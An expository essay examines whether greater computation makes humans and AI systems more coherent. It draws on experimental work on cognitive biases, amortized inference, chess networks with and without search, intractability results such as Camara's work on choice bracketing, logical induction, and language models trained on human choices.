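Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke rules they had endorsed. Many people revised their choices to follow the rules. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had found more resistance in 1974. They gave people arguments for and against the independence axiom, and many kept their Allais choices, which violate it.

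The procedures may explain some of the difference. Someone who has just endorsed a rule may feel obliged to stick to it, even if she doesn't care much about it. Slovic and Tversky's participants read a case for each side, which made it easier to reject the axiom. Neither result gives a reliable estimate of how many people would defend their choices after long, independent thought, but together they suggest that people differ.

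People's doubts about their own choices also suggest that many see little to correct. In a follow-up with 600 participants, Bernheim and colleagues asked why they were less than fully confident. The main reason implied room for improvement, such as not having thought carefully, in only 22 per cent of cases for gambles, compared with 52 per cent for riskless choices. In half the cases involving gambles, the main reason was that the chosen gamble might turn out badly, which more thought cannot rule out.

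### What the three kinds of bias imply

The evidence suggests three groups of biases: those that shrink with effort, those that shrink only with a taught method or outside help, and those that people defend on reflection. Some biases belong to more than one group.

| Bias | More effort or pay | Other help | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter between guesses | Averaging two guesses reduces it | – | Shrinks with effort |
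| Bat-and-ball errors | 38% to 48% right | Many fail even with hints | Partly shrinks with effort |
| Anchoring | Less in the bus task, no less in Nairobi | – | Unclear |
| Base-rate neglect | No gain with percentages | Counts and diagram: 11% to 26% right | Needs a method |
| Abstract card errors | No gain | Familiar setting: 14% to 57% right | Needs a method |
| Allais choices | – | Many revise when shown a conflict, many do not | Partly defended |

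Biases that shrink with effort fit the resource account best. In these cases the person already has a suitable procedure, such as guessing again or checking a sum, and would use it more if it took less time or mattered more. But in Nairobi, even scores on the puzzles rose by only ten points when the reward was a hundred times larger.

Biases that take a special method to correct are harder for the account to explain. Lieder and Griffiths judge a procedure by its average performance, so they can reply that a person using an efficient procedure may still not change her approach for a single high-stakes question. Suppose someone makes 10,000 small judgements worth one point each and one large judgement worth 100 points. If checking whether a judgement deserves a special method takes 0.05 points of effort, checking every time takes about 500 points. She is better off never checking, even if she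 then gets the large judgement wrong.

This defence is reasonable, but it does not quite fit what happened. The students did notice the stakes, because they spent 40 per cent longer on their answers, but thinking for longer didn't work for most of the tasks. A defender could still say that nobody had prepared the students for abstract card problems, so they had no better procedure to use. If so, they were limited by what they had learned, and extra computation would help only if they used some of it to look for a new method.

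The defence also implies that people who repeatedly face the same important decision should eventually learn a better way to make it. Enke and colleagues cite studies that found biases in the high-stakes work of professional golfers, loan officers and asylum judges. These studies show that years of practice with serious consequences do not always remove a bias, but they cannot show how much experience had helped, because they did not carefully compare high stakes with low ones.

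The defence would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which biases incentives should reduce, namely those where people already know a better procedure. The Nairobi results roughly fit that prediction. Pay helped students with the puzzles, where they could check their first answer by adding two numbers, but not with the abstract cards.

Bernheim and colleagues distinguish improvable choices from mistakes. A choice is *improvable* if someone with the same information and goals but perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. It is a *mistake* only if the person should have chosen differently given her own limits. A sensible shortcut may therefore lead to choices that are improvable but are not mistakes. The argument from human limits to coherent AI needs human incoherence to be improvable, but it does not need people to use their limited resources well.

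Some people who make the Allais choices revise them when they see that the choices conflict. They had failed to notice the conflict, and greater computing power could help them find others like it, since checking many separate choices against each other takes a lot of comparing. It is less likely to change the minds of people who have already seen the conflict and kept their choices.

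## Amortized inference: reusing past computation in brains and neural networks

When the cards stood for drinkers in a bar, most of the Nairobi students knew which ones to turn over, probably because they had learned how age limits work long before the experiment. In much everyday judgement, people may likewise do the hard thinking once, or over years of practice, and later reuse the result. Computer scientists call this amortized inference, after the accounting practice of spreading a large one-off payment over many years. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) described it as doing computation upfront so that a program can answer a wide range of questions quickly later.

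Reuse saves effort, but it creates a new way to be incoherent. Two of a person's stored answers can conflict even if each was sensible when she learned it, and she may never notice if nothing makes her compare them.

### Learning a shortcut from slow answers

In its simplest form, the method has three steps.

1. Take many questions of the kind that usually comes up and answer each with a slow, reliable method.
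2. Adjust a fast mapping from questions to answers until its outputs are close to the slow ones.
3. Put new questions through the mapping alone.

The second step chooses the mapping's settings φ to minimise

average over questions x of D(q_φ(x), p(x))

Here p(x) is the exact answer, expressed as probabilities, q_φ(x) is the mapping's answer, and D is the divergence between them. The average weights each question by how often it comes up, so a mapping with limited capacity does best by answering common questions accurately, even if it answers rare ones badly.

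Suppose a mechanic judges by ear whether a squeal comes from a worn belt. The chance that it does is 20 per cent in ordinary cars and 80 per cent in one rare model, which makes up 5 per cent of the cars she sees. If her quick judgement uses the sound but not the model, the single answer with the smallest average divergence is about 22 per cent. That answer is two percentage points off for ordinary cars and 58 off for the rare model. If the rare model made up half the cars she sees, the best single answer would be 50 per cent.

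The review *Everything Is Prediction* defines the amortization gap as the extra loss from using one shared mapping instead of working out each case separately. More practice with the same mix of cars will not close the mechanic's gap, because 22 per cent is already her best single answer. Asking her again will not close it either, because she will give the same answer.

### Earlier questions that change later answers

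Many standard methods for calculating probabilities start from scratch each time, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people cannot work this way. Their example is a well-known picture that looks like random blotches until the viewer makes out a dalmatian, after which she sees the dog at once.

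To test whether people also reuse parts of their reasoning, they told 146 participants that an enemy was trying to bribe a hierarchy of officers. The general would defect with probability 0.5. Every other officer would defect with probability 0.7 if his superior defected and 0.3 if his superior stayed loyal. An easy question was about a middle-ranking officer, given what his two subordinates had done. A harder one was about the general, given the same kind of information and the behaviour of a second middle-ranking officer. Anyone who had already answered the easy question could use that answer as a step in the harder one.

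Suppose everyone whose behaviour she knows has defected. The right answers are 84 per cent for the middle-ranking officer and 80 per cent for the general. If she says 60 per cent for the first and reuses that answer correctly, she will say 73 per cent for the second.

Gershman and Goodman calculated what each person's answer to the harder question should be if it built on their answer to the easy one. The calculated and actual answers correlated at 0.28 among people who saw the easy question first, but not significantly among those who saw it later. The effect is modest, accounting for only about 8 per cent of the variation. But in a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster, relative to a similar one, when they had seen the easy question first.

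In this case, reuse made people more coherent. Their two answers were more consistent when one built on the other, even if both were wrong.

In *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2018), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar influence in three experiments with questions about natural scenes. The form of the first question affected answers to the second only when the two were related. A general effect of practice or tiredness would not depend on whether the questions were related.

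An earlier conference paper, *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, used a distracting mental task to investigate what people store. The results suggested that people keep a summary rather than the individual samples behind it, which would make stored answers hard to update. If the commuter remembers only that the bridge is usually quicker, she can't pick out the rainy mornings when she hears that it is raining. She has to imagine the traffic again or use a summary that doesn't fit.

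More memory would let a person store more answers, including answers to rarer questions. Gershman and Goodman suggest storing frequent inferences before rare ones, and storing simple ones that can serve as parts of others. Shared parts help keep answers consistent, but the more separate answers a person stores, the more chances there are for them to conflict.

### Base rates and the questions people usually meet

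People sometimes give too little weight to base rates, as most of the Nairobi students probably did with the cancer test. In other studies, they give too little weight to the new evidence. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) explains both errors by supposing that people learn a mapping from questions to answers that has limited capacity and is tuned to the questions they usually meet.

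In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have cancer, a positive result on the Nairobi cancer test means an 89 per cent chance of cancer. A doctor there could learn to answer "about 90 per cent" to every positive result and be right. The same answer would be far too high in a screening programme where 1 per cent of women have cancer, because the right answer there is 8 per cent. A doctor who worked where tests were all weak but patients' risks varied widely would learn the opposite habit, and pay too little attention to a strong test.

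Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by changing which questions people usually saw, and found that they could control whether people neglected the base rate or the evidence. This is stronger support than fitting a model to old results, because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause.

On this account, base-rate neglect comes from the limited capacity of the mapping, not from limited time for each question. That fits the Nairobi result, where students spent longer on the percentage version and did no better. The result does not prove the theory, because students would also have failed if they had never learned a method for such problems. Either way, the doctor could get the right answer by doing the calculation instead of relying on habit.

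### Two good answers that contradict each other

A courier company's clerk answers questions about parcels. Local parcels arrive on time 90 per cent of the time, and overseas parcels 60 per cent of the time. Of the customers who ask "Will it arrive on time?", 80 per cent have a local parcel. Those who ask "Will it be late?" tend to be more worried, and 80 per cent of them have an overseas parcel. The clerk has learned one quick answer to each question and gives it without looking up the parcel's route.

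- On time: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent
- Late: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 per cent

Each answer is right on average for the customers who ask that question. But if a customer asks both questions about the same parcel, the answers add up to 118 per cent. The contradiction doesn't come from noise or too few samples, and more experience with the same customers would only make the clerk surer of both numbers.

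She could make her two answers coherent with one subtraction if she noticed that the questions were opposites. She might keep the 84 per cent and change the other answer to 16 per cent. But if the parcel was going overseas, the correct value for that answer would be 40 per cent, and 16 would be further from it than her original answer.

### Chess without search

A trained neural network works much like the clerk. Its input goes through a fixed series of layers, and each forward pass takes about as much arithmetic for a hard question as for an easy one. Chess is a good place to study what a single pass misses, because researchers can compare a network's output from one pass with the result of a search through possible continuations of the game.

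In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) followed the three steps on a large scale. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained networks to predict the 15.3 billion evaluations. The finished network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching through the replies. It can't rely on memorised positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

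The largest network reached a rating of 2,299 in a tournament between programs, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. On chess's Elo scale, a player rated 412 points lower than an opponent should score about nine points in 100 games. Against people in fast online games, the same network reached 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because ratings depend on the pool of opponents and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

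The difference from Stockfish reflects more than the amortization gap, partly because Stockfish also receives the earlier moves of the game. Comparing one network with and without search measures the gap more cleanly. The tournament included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose network outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. Leela's rating was 2,292 when it played the policy's most probable move and 2,858 when it used the same network to guide 400 steps of search.

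Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how this gain grows. He trained a small network for two and a half days on one machine, then tested it with different amounts of search. His ratings use a different scale from the tournament's, so the ratings in the table can be compared only with each other.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | – |
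| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches raised the rating more than the next 99,900 did. But the rating was still rising at 100,000 searches, so search could find a great deal that the network's immediate judgement left out.

### Two answers inside one network

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found something close to the clerk's contradiction in Leela. For each layer, they worked out which move the policy would choose if the network stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet, safe move instead.

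In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value output conflicted with its policy, rating the position after the winning move above the position after the move the policy chose. The two outputs share most of the network, but the program does not compare them when it just plays the policy's highest-ranked move.

Safe play is sensible in ordinary positions, and these puzzles probably never came up in training. Sandmann and colleagues tested the same puzzles with the search that had produced Leela's training data, and it gave the winning move 93 per cent of its visits on average. Training would therefore have rewarded the right move if such positions had occurred. The researchers also shifted the network's internal activity away from giving weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72 per cent of the puzzles. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety caused many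 of the failures.

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained failed in a different way. It sometimes switched between two winning plans, which could turn a certain win into a draw or even a loss. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five. The network also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch plans without any single move scoring worse than the alternatives. Training a larger network on the same scores would not teach it to prefer the quicker checkmate.

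### Bigger networks, broader training and more thinking

The clerk could improve in three ways, which have different effects on her contradiction.

| Change | "On time" | "Late" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 34% | Incoherent |
| Learns a separate answer for each route | 90% or 60% | 10% or 40% | Coherent and accurate |
| Hears each question equally often about both routes | 75% | 25% | Coherent, but wrong for both routes |
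| Subtracts one answer from 100 | 84% | 16% | Coherent, but wrong for both routes |

Learning a separate answer for each route takes more capacity, which in a neural network usually means more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the tournament, networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters reached ratings of 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299. A better design can also improve the mapping. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used a design suited to the geometry of the board. Their 191-million-parameter network reached 2,374 from a single forward pass, with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move of the 270-million-parameter network.

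Broader training changes which questions are common for a network. Miłosz and colleagues started with a network trained to imitate a search program. The training positions for such a network mostly come from play in which both sides search, but different positions arise when it plays without search. They therefore trained it further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

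The gains came from near misses, where the original network had ranked the right move second or third. The extra training did not help when the original network had given the right move a probability below about 5 per cent. A network that learns from its own games has to try a move before it can learn that the move is good.

A copy trained only on puzzles improved more on puzzles than any other version but lost about 260 rating points in normal play. When capacity is fixed, concentrating on rare cases can worsen performance on common ones. The same would happen to the mechanic if half of her cars were suddenly the rare model.

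Test-time compute is the computation a trained model does to answer the question at hand. It applies the same mapping more than once without changing it. Monroe and colleagues also had their network evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that led to the best position. This took about 20 times as much computation and, with no further training, raised the network's rating from 2,374 to 2,466 and its puzzle accuracy from 93.5 to 97.2 per cent.

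### When extra thinking follows old habits

The searches in these programs rely on the networks they are meant to correct. At each step, a program of this kind explores the move with the highest score, which in Braun's system is

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's estimated value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy gave the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move. The second part of the score directs the search towards moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried.

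Suppose there are only two moves, and the untried one starts with an estimated value 0.3 below the favourite's. If the policy gives the untried move a probability of 10 per cent, the search first tries it after 17 visits. At 1 per cent, this takes about 580 visits, and at zero it never happens. A policy that gives a sacrifice too low a probability therefore also delays the search that could find it. Sandmann and colleagues saw this in Leela. With enough search, the program found the moves its policy had rated as unlikely, but it needed more search than when the policy came from the second-to-last layer, where the preference for safety was weaker.

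The network also supplies most of the values. Whenever a line of play stops before the end of the game, the search has to use the network's estimate of the last position. If those estimates are wrong for a whole family of positions, a search that stays within that family may repeat the error thousands of times.

Language models that reason at length before answering do something similar. Sandmann and colleagues compare such a model to a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Each step comes from further forward passes through the same network. Training also shapes how the model reasons, including which approach it tries first, whether it checks a result and when it stops. A longer chain can solve problems that a single pass could not, such as the clerk's subtraction. But if the model has not learned to look for conflicts with its other answers, it may use the extra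 steps to elaborate on its first idea.

When a chess program's search reaches checkmate, the rules determine the result, which overrides the network's estimate. A language model can similarly check arithmetic with a calculator, or a proof with a program that verifies each step. When it estimates the probability of a war or judges which of two jobs is better, it usually relies on the same learned patterns to produce the answer and to check it.

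## Why full coherence is computationally intractable

Even if a language model looked for conflicts among its answers, it would soon have too many combinations to check. Suppose it predicts how three committee members will vote on a proposal, and gives each pair an 80 per cent chance of disagreeing. Any two of these estimates are compatible, but all three together are not. With only two ways to vote, at least two members must agree, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree. The three probabilities can therefore add up to no more than 200 per cent, but they add up to 240.

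Comparing beliefs two at a time would never reveal this conflict. A program can find it by listing all eight ways the votes could fall and checking that no assignment of probabilities to them reproduces the three beliefs. But each extra member doubles the list, so n yes-or-no propositions give 2ⁿ cases.

| Propositions | Cases | Time at 10¹⁸ cases a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
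| 85 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁶⁴ years |

Doubling a computer's speed lets it check one more proposition in the same time, and making it a billion times faster lets it check about 30 more. Three hundred propositions is a small number of beliefs for a person, and even smaller for a model trained on much of the internet.

### What the hardness theorems add

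Listing every case is the slowest method, and better ones can avoid most of the calculation. If 300 propositions form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before, calculating all 300 probabilities takes about 1,200 multiplications.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that no shortcut for calculating probabilities is likely to work for every network of beliefs. His argument links probability to a logic puzzle called satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a given formula true. If a coin toss decides each value, the formula has an above-zero probability of being true exactly when some combination makes it true. A program that could always calculate probabilities quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which would also give fast solutions to hundreds of other hard problems. Nobody has proved that such fast solutions are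 impossible, but most experts believe they are. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists accepted this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

Approximate answers can be just as hard to compute. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer less than 50 percentage points from the right probability for every network and every set of evidence. That guarantee would be very weak, since someone who always answers "50 per cent" is never more than 50 points off. Sampling, for example, is slow when the evidence is improbable. If the evidence had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, a person who imagined cases at random would need about a billion draws to find one that matched it.

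Both theorems concern the worst case. They imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but a typical network may be easy. Horvitz noted that the difficult networks are those in which propositions are connected by more than one route, and that medical problems often need such networks.

### Coherence without usefulness

Coherence alone takes almost no computation. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will never have circular preferences. An agent that is certain all 300 propositions are false can assign a probability to any combination of them by substituting "false" for each one. Its beliefs obey every axiom of probability as long as the propositions could all be false together, but they are badly wrong, like those of the desert forecaster who predicts rain every day.

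The difficulty comes from trying to be both coherent and effective. An effective agent has to respond to evidence and pursue goals that may depend on many decisions at once.

### Deciding in separate brackets

The economist Modibo Camara studied this combination in choices. In his model, a person faces many decisions at once, such as which of two shares to buy in each of 50 industries. Each option is a gamble, and the gambles may be correlated. He makes these assumptions:

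- Her choices maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, whatever options she faces.
- Her choices are tractable, which means that a computer program could make them in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu. This is generous, because even the hundredth power would qualify.
- The outcomes are interchangeable, as a dollar from one share is with a dollar from another.
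- P ≠ NP.

From these, Camara proves that her utility function must be a sum of separate parts:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

A person with such a function can make each decision without looking at the others, which economists call narrow bracketing.

One of his examples shows what this leaves out. For each of several fruits, a person chooses between a ticket that wins her the fruit if a coin lands heads and one that wins it if the same coin toss lands tails. She can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil. With an apple and a banana, she should choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees her a fruit. If she decides about each fruit separately, both tickets look equally good, so she may choose heads twice and go hungry half the time.

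The problem is easy with two fruits and a coin. But if there are many fruits and many equally likely events, and in each event she gets a fruit only if she holds at least one of two particular tickets, then finding the tickets that cover the most events is another form of the satisfiability puzzle. Going from 15 fruits to 30 only about doubles the length of the menu, but it raises the number of ticket combinations from 32,768 to over a billion.

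The result also restricts attitudes to risk. If an investor cares only about her total income, then under the formula its value to her must be proportional to its size, so she must be indifferent to risk. An investor who dislikes risk therefore cannot both maximise expected utility on every menu and decide in a reasonable time.

If outcomes are not assumed to be interchangeable, some links between decisions become manageable. In Camara's example, someone has to choose a city and many products. She can decide how much petrol and how many snow boots she would buy in Los Angeles, do the same for Chicago, and then pick the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. He proves, under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, that all tractable choices that satisfy the axioms are equivalent to some form of it. The largest group of decisions that a person considers together can grow only with the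 logarithm of the total number of decisions, so doubling the total adds only a fixed number to the group.

People seem to decide in brackets. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68 to 78 per cent of participants in its experiments as narrow bracketers, who consider each decision separately, and 6 to 13 per cent as people who considered their decisions together. Intractability alone is unlikely to explain this, since laboratory tasks usually involve few enough decisions that participants could compare every combination.

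### Doing better by breaking the axioms

Camara's second result is harder to reconcile with the argument that capable agents will become coherent. A simplified version of a menu from his proof illustrates it. A machine will draw one of 100 numbered balls, and an investor makes 98 decisions. In the first, she chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if ball 1 is drawn and one that pays $1 if ball 99 or 100 is drawn. In the second, she chooses between a ticket for ball 2 and another ticket for balls 99 and 100, and so on. Her utility is the square root of her total winnings.

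If she brackets narrowly, she always takes the ticket for balls 99 and 100, because two balls are better than one. She then has a 2 per cent chance of winning $98 and otherwise gets nothing.

A greedy method makes the decisions in order, taking into account the tickets she already has but assuming that later decisions will pay nothing. It also picks balls 99 and 100 the first time. A second ticket for those balls would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.008 to her expected utility, while a ticket for ball 2 adds 0.01. From then on, it picks a different ball each time.

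| Method | Tickets for balls 99 and 100 | Other tickets | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow brackets | 98 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Greedy | 1 | 97 | 0.99 |

The greedy method finds the best combination here, and the bracketing investor gets a fifth of its value. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 balls, she would get only a fiftieth. Camara proves that, for many goals of this type, the share of the best possible payoff that any tractable and coherent method can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff.

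The bracketing investor is perfectly coherent because she acts exactly like someone who wants to maximise her average winnings in dollars, but her real goal is different. The greedy method serves her real goal better, although it breaks the continuity axiom. It makes early decisions without considering later ones, so the smallest gain on the first ticket outweighs any loss on the rest.

She could also run both methods on each menu and use the better result. This never does worse than bracketing and still guarantees half of the best payoff. But her method now changes with the menu, so she may choose A over B from one menu and B over A from another.

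Omohundro expected agents to remove their irrationality because it wastes resources. In Camara's model, however, an agent with limited computation can have a reason to keep it, because switching from the greedy method to an equally practical coherent one could make the agent lose most of what it wanted. Camara's guarantees concern the least favourable menus, so an agent that rarely meets them would lose less.

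### Beliefs that become coherent only in the limit

Coherent beliefs must satisfy the axioms for mathematical facts as well as for events. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner must be certain of the output of every computation that ever finishes, as Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence*, but a real machine has to run those computations first.

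*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a machine can meet. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 60 per cent, traders can buy or sell for 60 cents a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices.

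Suppose the reasoner gives a program a 60 per cent chance of outputting 0 and a 60 per cent chance of outputting 1. A trader can sell the reasoner a share in each outcome, each paying $1 if that outcome occurs, for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out at most $1. If the reasoner makes the same mistake with one program after another, the trader's profits grow without limit. To meet the standard, the reasoner must eventually learn that the two outputs exclude each other, even for programs it has not yet run.

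Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines a growing list of trading strategies into one. Each day it looks for prices that limit how much the combined strategy can gain, however the facts turn out. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so the total gain stays below $1. The algorithm finds these prices by trying one set after another and checking each set against every combination of truth values for the statements being traded, which is the 2ⁿ enumeration again.

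If remote digits of π are hard to predict, such a reasoner learns to give a 10 per cent chance to each digit being a 7. Its beliefs become fully coherent as time approaches infinity, but on any particular day they may still contradict one another. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and their bounds on how fast it converges are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. The theory therefore supports the idea that more thinking can make beliefs more coherent, but nobody can use it to predict how coherent a system with ten times today's compute would be.

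### Following rules that keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They wanted a standard that, unlike Savage's theory, would let an agent treat a distant binary digit of π as a fair coin flip if computing that digit was infeasible.

The agent faces a long series of decisions and estimates the reward it will receive from each one. It also considers simple rules, each of which specifies an option to choose and the reward to expect from it. The standard has two requirements.

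1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed what it earns on average.
2. If a rule keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. It can go on rejecting the rule only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure amount, sometimes 0.6 and sometimes 0.3, and a bet that pays the value (0 or 1) of a remote binary digit of π. One rule recommends the sure amount and promises that amount. That promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure amount. Another rule recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. By the first requirement, the agent has to earn what it estimates. An agent that can't predict the digits can do this only by taking the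 sure amount when it is 0.6 and betting when it is 0.3.

An agent that meets this standard also resists money pumps in the long run. If one of its options always guarantees a certain reward, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. But it may lose money while it learns, and the standard doesn't require its beliefs to be coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could imply coherence.

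More compute would let the agent test more complicated rules. But the agent always needs somewhat more computing time than the rules it tests, so no agent can test every rule it would have time to run.

### Whether human shortcuts can be optimal

Bounded optimality compares a program only with others the same machine could run, so it doesn't require impossible calculations. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that designing a program that meets this standard is generally hard. This difficulty is also a problem for the claim that people's heuristics are the best their brains can run.

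The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has long argued that psychologists take intractability too lightly. When a theory implies that the mind solves an intractable problem, many reply that people solve it with heuristics. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) reject this reply. A quick heuristic can't always give the theory's answer, because then the problem would not be intractable. And if people use a heuristic that gives different answers, the theory does not describe what they do. Saying that people only approximate the answer doesn't help much, because approximation can be intractable too.

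Others reply that people only behave "as if" they made the calculation. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examined five meanings of this phrase and concluded that none avoids the problem. Camara's proofs illustrate why. If someone's choices always matched the results of an intractable calculation, a programmer could turn hard logic puzzles into menus and read the solutions from her choices.

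Lieder and Griffiths answer part of this objection by judging people only against procedures the brain can run, and by leaving the search for good ones to evolution and learning. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) extends the objection to evolution. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit programs, and evolution could have tried only a tiny fraction of them. It could still have found good procedures, but there is little reason to assume that it found the best. If some human contradictions come from procedures that were never the best available, a person who thought faster but in the same way would still have those contradictions.

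### Problems with structure

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising such theories so that they no longer require an intractable calculation, for example by restricting them to situations where the calculation is manageable. A defender of coherent AI can similarly argue that real problems have structure, and that an AI system may need to be coherent only where its beliefs or decisions affect one another.

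Suppose 300 propositions fall into 30 groups of ten, and propositions in different groups have little to do with each other. Checking each group separately takes 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 cases, instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰ for all 300 together. With more compute, a program could also check every pair of groups. There are 435 pairs with about a million cases each, or 456 million cases, which an ordinary computer can handle. The program would still miss conflicts that appear only when three groups are considered together, as with the three committee members, but such conflicts should rarely matter where the links between groups are weak.

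In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a similar objection to worst-case reasoning. He imagines an algorithm that takes a minute for 99 per cent of problems and a year for the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and settle for a worse choice in the remaining cases. He accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that the agent would not be rational in the standard sense, because the axioms require the best choice every time.

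His answer defends the theorem but does not show that the remaining 1 per cent matters in practice. The argument that AI will be coherent because it lacks human limits requires only that incoherence shrink, and a system that contradicts itself in 1 per cent of cases would be far more coherent than a person. He also notes that intractability does not prevent a program from choosing coherently from any fixed list of menus, because the program can store the right answers. Developers who know which contradictions would be harmful can therefore repair them one at a time.

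This reply works best in fields where people already know which beliefs affect one another. In medicine, Horvitz found that the links often formed the difficult kind of network. A system can also divide its beliefs into the wrong groups. If it treats a drug's price and its side effects as unrelated, it will never check them against each other, even if a cheaper manufacturing process changed both. Finding such links takes computation too, and the number of possible links grows quickly with the number of beliefs. More compute can therefore make a system much more coherent on a problem of fixed size, but it helps less if the problems grow as well.

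## Inconsistency copied from human text and inconsistency from a model's own limits

Intractable problems limit any machine, but a language model may also contradict itself simply because it learned from text by people who contradict themselves. In the model's output, a copied contradiction can look just like one caused by too little computation.

A language model is a network first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. It scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose a model learns from many answers to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Half the answers are to the wording about lives saved, where 72 per cent of people chose the certain rescue, and half are to the wording about deaths, where 22 per cent did. A network too small to take the wording into account does best by giving the certain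 rescue a probability of 47 per cent every time. A larger network can learn the figure for each wording. It then predicts better than the smaller network, but it also shows a framing effect that the smaller one doesn't.

Suppose instead that training rewards a model for finding the programme that saves more lives on average. A third of 600 is 200, so the programmes are equal under both wordings. A model that can't do this calculation may respond to the words "saved" and "die" instead, and more computation should remove its framing effect.

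Most AI assistants are trained on human text and then trained further, so later training can override habits copied from the text. In Ortega and Braun's model, an agent starts from prior probabilities and departs further from them as its resources grow. If human text supplies the prior and later training rewards right answers, extra computation can correct a copied bias. There is no reason to expect this correction where training never favoured the unbiased answer.

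### A model trained to choose as people do

A model's capacity can help it imitate people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict what participants in psychology experiments would choose. Their data covered 160 experiments, about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. They left the original network unchanged and added parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of its size.

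They then tested the model, called Centaur, on participants it had not seen. It gave their actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for specialised psychological models. It also predicted people's answers on a logical reasoning test better than Llama did, although its new training data contained no such tests. In one experiment, participants had found it easier to predict other people than an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur had the same weakness, with 64 per cent accuracy for people and 35 per cent for the agent.

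The model's scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks did not fall, so its more human-like behaviour did not come from a loss of ability. In further tests on unfamiliar kinds of experiment, smaller models captured human behaviour less consistently.

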